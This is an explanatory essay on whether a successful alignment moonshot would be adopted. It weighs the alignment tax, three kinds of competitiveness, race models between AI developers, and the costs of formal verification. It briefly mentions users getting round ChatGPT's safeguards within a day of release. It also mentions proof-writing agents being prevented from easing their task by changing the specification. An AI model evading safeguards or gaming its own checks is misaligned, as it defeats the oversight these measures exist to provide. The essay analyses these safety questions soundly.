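# Would a Successful Alignment Moonshot Be Competitive Enough to Be Adopted?

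## Alignment moonshots and what it means for one to be competitive

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of it tries to make mainstream AI safer. Mainstream AI is built by the prevailing methods, and consists chiefly of large trained neural networks that come without formal guarantees. An alignment moonshot is a research programme that starts from a different kind of system. It has a low chance of success, but if it succeeded, it would yield AI far safer than current methods can produce.

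Even if such a programme succeeds, people may not use the resulting system, because it may work less well than mainstream AI, cost more, or arrive years later. When designing a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, David Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI* the objections that the programme would have to overcome. Sceptics hold that nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world, and that training an AI system to provably meet such a specification would not be economically competitive. They also hold that even if both problems were solved, "no one would really use" the resulting systems, because mainstream AI would spread through the economy instead.

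### Two candidates

Dalrymple's programme set out to make guaranteed safe AI practical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every input. Weaker guarantees put an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or estimate that limit more accurately as computation increases. One proposed use is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the system would accept a sequence only if it could verify that the risk of harmful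 use was below a conservative bound. This approach is attractive because ordinary testing can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The weak point is the world model, since a guarantee doesn't cover harms that the model leaves out.

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation, which matches outputs without reproducing their causes. A language model trained on a person's diary is a simulation. It can copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. The argument that emulations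 would be safe, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a system derived from humans should have similar motivations and values. The same work cautions that these may include aggression and power-seeking. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about Dalrymple's interest in the idea, the purpose of emulation is to run alignment researchers faster rather than to make them more productive.

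Emulation is a long shot. A workshop cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* judged it potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety, and also the least feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly towards it, and they report that no method has yet recorded single electrical spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping the brain's structure has gone better. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which contains more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it to play Doom*, 2026). A human brain has roughly half a million times as many. Guaranteed safe AI is less remote, because engineers already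 verify small pieces of software, but nobody has a world model or a specification that would cover a general-purpose AI system.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is everything a user or developer gives up by choosing a safer system over the best less safe one. It consists of lower performance, higher cost and delay. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Despite its name, the tax includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on an AI safety forum, points out.

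The same LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system gives up nothing, so there is no reason to deploy an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. The entry puts the likely tax somewhere between the two. A technically successful moonshot could still have a tax very close to the maximum. For example, a system with a proof of safety would be a major scientific achievement, but few people would want it if it needed a week to answer a simple question.

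The concept is harder to apply to moonshots. Christiano's description fits an AI system that could exist in an aligned and an unaligned version, where the tax is the gap between the two. A brain emulation has no unaligned version, so it has to be compared with the best mainstream system available for the same task, and that system keeps improving. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that emulated people would be more powerful than biological ones while keeping human values. This may well be true, but a prospective buyer would compare them with mainstream AI.

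Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises both responses. To get the tax paid, advocates can persuade individual companies or governments to bear the extra cost, or help groups of them coordinate so that all bear it together. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A moonshot is an extreme attempt to advance an alignable kind of AI, but success in the laboratory may leave much of the tax in place. Further engineering could then reduce it, while laws and government purchasing could get people to pay what remains. A commentary on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, a post that presents the 2019 talk, counts improving the ability to pay as one of the main jobs of policy work.

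The alignment tax may also fall as safety work is reused. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast guaranteed safe AI with thorough testing, which a developer must presumably pay for again with each new system. Once developed, specifications and verification methods could serve many systems at a low marginal cost, which would give developers less reason to skimp on safety. This seems more convincing for a power grid, where the definition of safe operation changes slowly, than for a general-purpose assistant, whose specification would have to grow with every new use. In either case, someone has to pay for the first system before there are any savings.

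### Three kinds of competitiveness

Different disadvantages matter in different competitions, which a single figure for the alignment tax would hide. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, therefore separates three properties. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can create it sooner than its rivals, or not much later.

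Consider an invented system, a general-purpose AI with a safety guarantee. On the day of its release it works as well as the best mainstream AI then on sale, and at the same price. But it arrives four years after mainstream AI first reached a comparable level. It is performance-competitive and cost-competitive, and it fails on date. How much does this matter? Kokotajlo offers three scenarios, as illustrations and not as forecasts, and the answer differs between them:

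| Scenario | What mostly decides the outcome | Prospects of the late system |
|---|---|---|
| One project's AI improves itself very rapidly and gives its owners a decisive advantage | Date | It arrives after the contest is over |
| AI gradually takes over the world economy across several decades, with no dominant power | Cost and performance | Good, since four years hardly matter |
| Powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade | Performance | Useful in the later years, if its side has lasted that long |

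In Kokotajlo's first scenario, a project building a system twice as capable as its rival's at half the price loses because it needs 100 days longer. In the second, the same delay would be trivial, and the advantages in capability and price would be overwhelming.

The hypothetical system is a generous case, because its builders somehow matched mainstream AI even though it kept improving during the four years they worked. If they had aimed to match the best mainstream AI available when they began, their system would have performed worse than its competitors by the time it was released. The three kinds of competitiveness are distinct by definition, but in a fast-moving field a system that fails on date tends to fail on performance too.

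Dalrymple's £59 million programme ran into something similar. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that would work with its verification tools, but ARIA cancelled the selection of the team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded expectations and that many of the necessary capabilities now seemed likely to appear soon by default. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis published in May 2026, Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann reports that £18 million moved to the verification tools instead. She also judges that timely international consensus on the programme's original safeguard, a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only within verified limits, has become less likely. Rapid progress in mainstream AI thus seemed likely to make verification easier, but it also shortened the time in which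 a safer way of deploying AI could become the norm.

### Who would adopt, and how widely

Adoption is not a single decision by a single actor. At least four kinds of adopter matter, and each would weigh the penalties differently.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, are probably the hardest to persuade, because their position depends on performance and timing. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that, before anything has gone wrong, the danger of being scooped by a rival is more salient than the benefit of precautions, which may also prove unnecessary. Developers might pass some of a cost penalty on to their customers, but they can't do the same with a performance penalty, because the customers can leave.

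A business customer is more narrowly concerned with whether the system does a particular job. Dalrymple expects demand wherever reliability matters, which means outside entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Some businesses that need reliability may not trust mainstream AI at all because mistakes are too expensive, so the safe system would compete with human teams there. These customers could benefit from a safe system even if it were weaker than frontier AI.

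A government can also be a customer, and it can make rules for everyone else. It answers to the public for accidents, which gives it a reason to tolerate higher costs. It may also value the guarantee for its own sake. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications would let regulators and the public examine and challenge the assumptions behind a safety claim.

A military would probably accept a high price for safe AI but not worse performance, much like the factions in Kokotajlo's third scenario, for which capable AI advisers matter far more than cheap ones. But safety can be part of military performance, because an army that expects the enemy to attack its computers needs them to withstand attack. Ammann cites a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including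 a crewed helicopter.

How far adoption goes also matters. In full replacement, the safe design replaces mainstream AI wherever AI could do great harm. In partial use, it runs some systems while mainstream AI runs the rest. Partial use is much easier to achieve because it needs only some adopters for whom the benefits outweigh the tax. Dalrymple planned to begin with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple and colleagues add that verified sensors, remote kill switches and other limited products would be useful even if the most ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI proved infeasible. The equivalent for emulation would be a small staff of emulated researchers in a world that otherwise ran on mainstream AI.

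A verified grid controller makes the grid safer, but it doesn't stop a careless developer from building a dangerous system somewhere else. Fully replacing mainstream AI would stop that developer too, but only if even the least careful developers chose the safe design or had to use it. Evidence that hospitals or grid operators would buy verified AI is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers would give up mainstream AI.

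### Adoption as a factor in a moonshot's value

The benefit of a moonshot arrives only if the research succeeds and somebody then uses the result. Its expected value is therefore a product:

**expected value = chance of technical success × chance of adoption, given success × benefit if adopted**

Suppose that a moonshot has a 10 per cent chance of success, that success has a 10 per cent chance of leading to full replacement, and that full replacement would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.1 of a percentage point. A funder who considered only the chance of technical success would estimate a full percentage point, ten times too much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why work on adoption might be worthwhile. Raising the chance of either adoption or technical success to 50 per cent would multiply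 the expected reduction by five, but a 50 per cent chance of technical success may be unachievable for a moonshot.

The calculation can also include partial use as a separate outcome. If a successful moonshot also had a 40 per cent chance of partial use, and partial use lowered the risk by one point, the total expected reduction in risk would be 0.1 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 1), or 0.14 of a point.

Estimating the chance of success and the chance of adoption is the hard part, and the two are not independent. A funder who counts any safe system as a success, however slow or expensive, will estimate a higher chance of success but a lower chance of adoption. Both estimates have to be for the same system, with the same penalties and the same date of arrival.

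The product also leaves out harm caused by the research itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers cannot reach whole emulations without first producing partial ones, which would give ordinary AI developers dangerous capabilities. That harm could occur even if nobody finished or adopted a whole emulation, so it has to be subtracted from the product. In the example, research that added more than 0.14 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would do more harm than good on average, no matter how safe the final system was.

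## How large a penalty rival developers would accept

Whether a frontier developer can afford a safer but weaker system depends largely on its rivals. If they adopt the same system, the developer gives up some profit for a while, but if they don't, it may lose the market altogether. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple used a simple model to try to work out when companies or states in this position would accept the penalty. The model has two players and two choices, and can be checked by hand.

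### The game in ARIA's 2024 thesis

Each player commits either to a safe design or to mainstream AI. Committing to the safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. That period lasts as long as some actor could cause a catastrophe with unsafe advanced AI and no adequate defence exists. Afterwards, restraint is unnecessary and the player can gain the full benefits of unconstrained AI.

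The payoffs depend on these quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Dalrymple's value |
|---|---|---|
| α₀ | Share of mainstream profit that the safe design earns during the restraint | 16.9% |
| T | Years of restraint | 10 |
| γ | Discount factor: what a pound due in a year is worth today | 1/1.0533, from an interest rate of 5.33% |
| β | Share of the value that the loser of a race keeps if the winner's mainstream AI is aligned | 10% |
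| Accident risk, safe design | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | 0.6% |
| Accident risk, mainstream AI | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | 50% |

The 50 per cent isn't an estimate from evidence. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident position between certain accident and certain success.

The first three quantities combine into a single number, α, the fraction of mainstream AI's total value that the safe design retains:

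**α = γ^T + α₀ × (1 − γ^T)**

The first term is the value of all the years after the restraint ends, when profits are back to normal. The second is the value of the reduced profits earned during the restraint. With Dalrymple's numbers, γ^T is 0.595, so α is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66 per cent.

An accident counts as 0 for both players, and winning the race with aligned mainstream AI counts as 1. Dalrymple also assumes that a player who chooses the safe design alone has a 5 per cent chance of winning, and that if both choose it, the loser gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. One player's expected payoffs are then:

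| | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses the safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.28, for example, is each player's expected payoff when both race using mainstream AI. Each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55, and the risk of an accident halves that. A player who defects against a restrained rival nearly always wins but still faces the accident risk, so their expected payoff is only 0.51.

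With these payoffs, each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither player would change alone. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they both choose the safe design, but a player who chooses it risks the rival choosing differently. Here, a player should choose the safe design only if the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

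In both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Deadlock, each player does better by choosing mainstream AI, whatever the rival does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would be better off if both chose the safe design, but they would need an enforceable agreement to do so. In a Deadlock, both prefer a mainstream race to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to make such an agreement.

### The same design in three different games

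Which of these games the players are in depends heavily on how dangerous they believe mainstream AI to be. Suppose that α is still 0.66, but the loser of a race keeps half the value and the safe design has a 5 per cent accident risk. A lone safe player still wins 5 per cent of the time, and for simplicity two safe players share equally. The payoffs to one player are:

| Believed accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Mainstream against a safe rival | Both mainstream | Safe against a mainstream rival | Game |
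|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.46 | Deadlock |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.41 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 | Stag Hunt |

The safe design is equally good in all three rows. The game changes from Deadlock to a Prisoner's Dilemma when players believe the risk is about 16 per cent, and to a Stag Hunt at about 37 per cent. Above about 89 per cent, a player would choose the safe design even against a rival who raced.

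A simple rule lies behind the Stag Hunt threshold. If safe players share equally, choosing the safe design against a safe rival pays whenever

**α × (1 − accident risk of the safe design) > 1 − accident risk of mainstream AI**

The odds of winning don't affect the decision, because a defector who loses to a safe rival gets the same payoff as a cooperator. Defecting therefore changes a developer's payoff only if the developer wins, and then the choice is between a reduced but fairly safe payoff and a full but dangerous one.

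The rule gives a rough estimate of the penalty rivals would accept. With Dalrymple's 0.6 per cent risk for the safe design, players who put the mainstream risk at 10 per cent would give up at most 9 per cent of the value of mainstream AI. Players who put it at 50 per cent would give up about half. If they earned nothing during the restraint, players would accept just under two years of it at the 10 per cent risk and about 13 years at the 50 per cent risk. If developers thought mainstream AI fairly safe, a successful moonshot would therefore need to be almost as good as its competitors to be adopted.

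Demonstrating the dangers of mainstream AI could increase adoption of the safe design as much as improving the design itself. But if ordinary safety research made mainstream AI somewhat safer, or merely made it look safer, developers would accept a smaller penalty.

### Why delay matters more than lost profit

A safe design that earned nothing for ten years would still have an α of about 59 per cent, only seven points lower than one that earned 16.9 per cent of mainstream profits over that period. With Dalrymple's other numbers, the game would still be a Stag Hunt. Keeping profits at 16.9 per cent but doubling the restraint to 20 years would lower α more, to 46 per cent, and turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. At an interest rate of 5.33 per cent, more than half of the value of a steady income comes after the first ten years, so α depends mostly on when full profits begin.

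This explains how Dalrymple could be optimistic about a design with a very large performance penalty. The thesis argues that a cooperative equilibrium would become possible if safe designs could end the acute risk period in less than 15 years and earn more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. This is roughly right but leaves no margin. At exactly those two limits, α is only about 49 per cent, and defecting has a slightly higher payoff than cooperating (0.50 against 0.48). Restraint for 15 years would need earnings of about 9 per cent, while earnings of 5 per cent would support just over 14 years.

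The thesis's main figure plots the years of research and development needed against economic competitiveness. Dalrymple estimates that safe designs are currently perceived as needing 30 years and being 3 per cent competitive, which is well inside the Deadlock zone. After a successful programme, they would be perceived as needing 13 years and being 6 per cent competitive, but would actually need 10 years and be 20 per cent competitive. Both of these points are in the Stag Hunt zone. The appendix gives 16.9 per cent instead of 20, and the caption of another figure gives 16.6. The discrepancy makes little difference, because α stays between 66 and 68 per cent whichever figure is right.

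The interest rate matters far more. Dalrymple took it from the US federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, to reflect the time preference of large flows of capital. A company racing for market leadership may demand a much higher return. With ten years of restraint and everything else unchanged, the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once the players discount the future by more than about 9.5 per cent a year. If the players are more patient and discount it by 1 per cent, a rate Dalrymple also considers, believing that the risk of an accident is about 9 per cent would be enough to make the game a Stag Hunt, compared with about 34 per cent at the original rate.

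The model also counts a year without AI profits and a year after a catastrophe as equally bad, with a value of zero. This is reasonable for a company that cares only about its profits, since it earns nothing in either case. It fits a government poorly, because a catastrophe might kill its citizens. If the model reflected that difference, α would be much closer to 1 for governments. They should therefore accept larger penalties than companies, even if both believe the same things about the risk.

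### Disagreement, secrecy and a third competitor

Other assumptions make cooperation look easier than it would be. The most important may be that players who choose the safe design split the payoff almost equally. Dalrymple justifies this on the grounds that the programme is multilateral, but nothing in the technology would make a successful developer share. If the loser got only 10 per cent as much as the winner, as in a mainstream race, both choosing the safe design would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.66, while defecting would still be worth 0.48, making the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agreement to adopt a safe design might therefore also have to set out how to divide the proceeds.

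Both players in the worked example also hold the same beliefs about accidents. Suppose instead that one developer puts the risk from mainstream AI at 50 per cent and its rival puts it at 10 per cent. The rival chooses mainstream AI whatever the other developer does. If the worried developer knows this, it races too, because it can get 0.38 by racing but only 0.27 by adopting the safe design alone. So persuading the most cautious developers achieves little if the least cautious one remains unconvinced.

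The model also rules out cheating, because each player makes one choice and keeps it for ten years. Real developers could secretly reconsider every month. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually adjust how fast they advance, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type they study. If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are possible, much as in a Stag Hunt, and if it is high, only pacing is possible. Restraint can therefore hold without a binding commitment, because each firm can respond when the other speeds up.

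Secrecy weakens this response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Safe designs whose use outsiders can verify would have an advantage here. Better safety research also helps, but the racing equilibrium can remain even if safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development.

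*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human participants, points to another problem with long commitments. In each round, a player advanced one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely, and games lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, and the player ahead at the end won a large prize, subject to a risk of a setback. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. Two developers that began a decade of restraint as equals would probably not stay equal, and the one that fell behind would have the stronger reason to abandon the commitment.

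There are more than two frontier developers, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The labs get through the period in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent under the common rule and 75 per cent in the race, though the 75 per cent is an input that Gan takes from a published scenario.

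If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Adding labs makes each one race harder, if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. Gan also finds that forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, would lower the risk only to 53.6 per cent. These figures depend on the chosen scenario, but they suggest that a safe design adopted by one of three or more developers would do little to slow the rest.

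### When developers can cut corners by degrees

Dalrymple treats each player as either safe or unsafe, but in practice a developer could adopt part of a safe design, or drop the checks that slow it down most. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this partial corner-cutting. Each team is randomly assigned a capability from a range and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the project avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level.

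The safety level each team chooses depends on the number of teams, their enmity (how much each minds another team's success) and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Suppose that the range of capability is 1, so that a team taking no precautions can just make up for the largest possible gap in capability. Two teams with maximum enmity, who know neither their own capability nor each other's, will each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

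Enmity is the counterpart of Dalrymple's β. A loser that keeps 10 per cent of the value has an enmity of 0.9. In Dalrymple's model, a player who loses to a careful rival gets almost as much as the winner, so the fear of losing to one hardly matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loser gives up just as much however careful the winner was, and the fear of losing drives the whole race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This need not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency, because the teams in their model can react to each other, and a team that knows a rival's position can deter it. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make only one choice, so knowing their position just helps them judge when recklessness is to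 their advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality for a safe design that developers must keep using for years.

*Racing to the Precipice* recommends favouring technologies where taking risks brings little advantage. This is in effect an argument for moonshots with a low alignment tax. It doesn't help a moonshot with a high tax, because developers would gain a large advantage by dropping its safeguards.

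### Subsidising the safer developer

A government might try to offset the tax by making computing power cheaper for whoever uses the safe design. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, using a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster harms everybody. The parameter θ, which describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, measures the alignment tax. It can be negative if customers want only safe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

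Among identical developers, cheaper computing power improves safety only if θ is low enough. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, θ must be below 1. Above 1, developers with more computing power become less safe, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety work raises it. A moonshot that lowered θ could reverse this effect, so that cheaper computing power made AI safer.

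A subsidy for a single developer has less predictable effects. If it is large enough, rivals practically cannot compete, and the favoured developer can be as safe as it likes. This holds only if developers value winning itself and gain nothing extra from higher performance. A modest subsidy can backfire if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival, because the rival may become less cautious to keep up and the favoured developer may be unable to compensate. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. A plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. For a moonshot, this would mean subsidising anyone who uses the safe design.

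### What customers would pay for

None of these models includes customers who choose between safer and less safe AI, though such customers might make safety profitable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates its fees. The businesses can then add their own safety training.

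Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains from having fewer accidents comes at its competitors' expense. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but the fees it negotiates recover only part of that benefit. A minimum safety standard raises total spending on safety in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market or discourage businesses from using AI.

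This is a problem for a moonshot, because a fundamentally safer design has to come from the supplier. A travel agency can retrain a chatbot but can't turn a mainstream model into one with a mathematical guarantee. The developer of such a model would bear the whole cost and might get too little of the benefit to justify it.

Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risk. An agency that buys a more reliable chatbot avoids lawsuits, but it would suffer from a global catastrophe whether or not it had bought the safe model. Customers therefore have good reason to pay for reliability but much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophe, which is what an alignment moonshot is mainly meant to provide.

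## What it costs to prove software correct

Guaranteed safe AI depends on formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have long used it on ordinary software, so its costs are fairly well known. The proofs used to be extremely expensive, although the finished programs ran almost as fast as unverified ones. In 2025 and 2026, AI made the proofs much cheaper, but writing a good specification is still hard.

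### How a machine-checked proof works

Suppose an engineer wants a verified program that takes two whole numbers and returns the larger. The engineer first writes a specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The engineer then writes code that returns a if a is greater than b, and otherwise returns b.

The engineer then has to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. If not, b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b. These two cases cover every pair of 64-bit numbers, of which there are more than 10³⁸, far too many to test. A proof checker, a program that applies the rules of logic, then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

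Engineers usually write such proofs with proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). The part that checks the proof can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) points out that this suits AI systems well, because the checker automatically rejects any step they make up. Other tools, such as the programming language Dafny, find much of the proof themselves. Dafny's users still often have to supply hints, for example a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), most developers have never learned the logic needed to write these hints.

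The proof isn't part of the finished program, so it uses no time or memory when the program runs. Proving the program correct requires labour and causes delay only once, however many people use it. Verification can slow a program down only indirectly, for example if engineers choose simpler code because it is easier to reason about.

### The kernel and the compiler

Two projects from the 2000s are still the standard examples. The first is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core software that controls what other programs may do with a computer's memory and devices. It was among the verified components that withstood the attacks in DARPA's tests. It has 8,700 lines of C code, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code. At the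 same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher because, as Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's thesis notes, the effort has scaled poorly with system size.

The kernel itself is fast. The performance of this type of kernel depends almost entirely on how quickly programs can send each other messages. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message. That was about 9 per cent more than the 206 cycles needed by a comparable unverified kernel, whose programmers had optimised the code by hand.

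The second project is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original should. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 7 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation, and about 12 per cent slower at its second.

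The proof also made CompCert measurably more reliable. John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers by generating random C programs and checking whether each program gave the same results when built with different compilers. By 2011 they had reported more than 300 bugs in various compilers. In CompCert they found errors only in parts the proof did not cover, despite using about six years of processor time to look for others.

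Both projects succeeded technically with a modest performance penalty, but they had little wider effect. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay from the verification company Galois, notes that almost none of the compilers and kernels in use are verified. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) likewise describes program verification as still outside the mainstream, despite its success in selected projects.

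CompCert is perhaps the closer parallel to a successful moonshot, because the expensive work is finished and a programmer could just use the result. Most don't, partly for reasons specific to CompCert, such as that it compiles only C and commercial users need a licence. A more general reason is that few programmers ever notice a compiler bug, so a perfect compiler solves a problem most of them don't know they have. Developers who have never seen a serious AI accident might feel much the same about a safety guarantee.

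### Why every change costs more

A proof applies to one version of a program. When the code changes, somebody has to repair the proof, and the repair can be much larger than the change.

Suppose a kernel has 50 operations, and its proof relies on 100 conditions that must always hold, such as that no two programs own the same block of memory. The engineers have to show that every operation preserves every condition, which takes 5,000 small proofs. They then add a feature that needs one new operation and five new conditions. The new operation has to preserve all 105 conditions, and each of the 50 old operations has to preserve the five new ones, which takes 355 more proofs. If the operations are all about the same size, the code has grown by 2 per cent and the proof by 7 per cent. Some old proofs may also fail because they relied on something that is no longer true.

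These numbers are invented, but they show why a verified program is at a disadvantage in a market where products change every few weeks. Its developers have to wait for a proof before releasing each update, while competitors can release theirs as soon as they pass their tests. The alignment tax therefore includes a small delay with every release as well as the large one at the start. Verified code needs fewer bug fixes, though, which recovers some of the time.

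### How far AI has cut the price

In 2025, AI systems could do parts of the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project.

By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs on a scale that people had never attempted. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. Claude turned these tests, which try many inputs to see whether any of them crashes the program, into specifications requiring that no input can. The proofs came to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026)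 reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One bug was in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

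Google DeepMind tackled a more demanding specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read old messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if the checker confirmed it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't make its task easier by changing what it had to prove.

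| Project | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code does what its specification requires | 200,000 | People, over 20 person-years |
| 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | The tested parts don't crash | 180 million | Claude |
| Signal's library | The machine code has certain security properties | 6.5 million | DeepMind's agents |

Proof length is a poor measure of achievement. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to program size, even though they show less. The extra length matters little if only a computer has to read the proofs.

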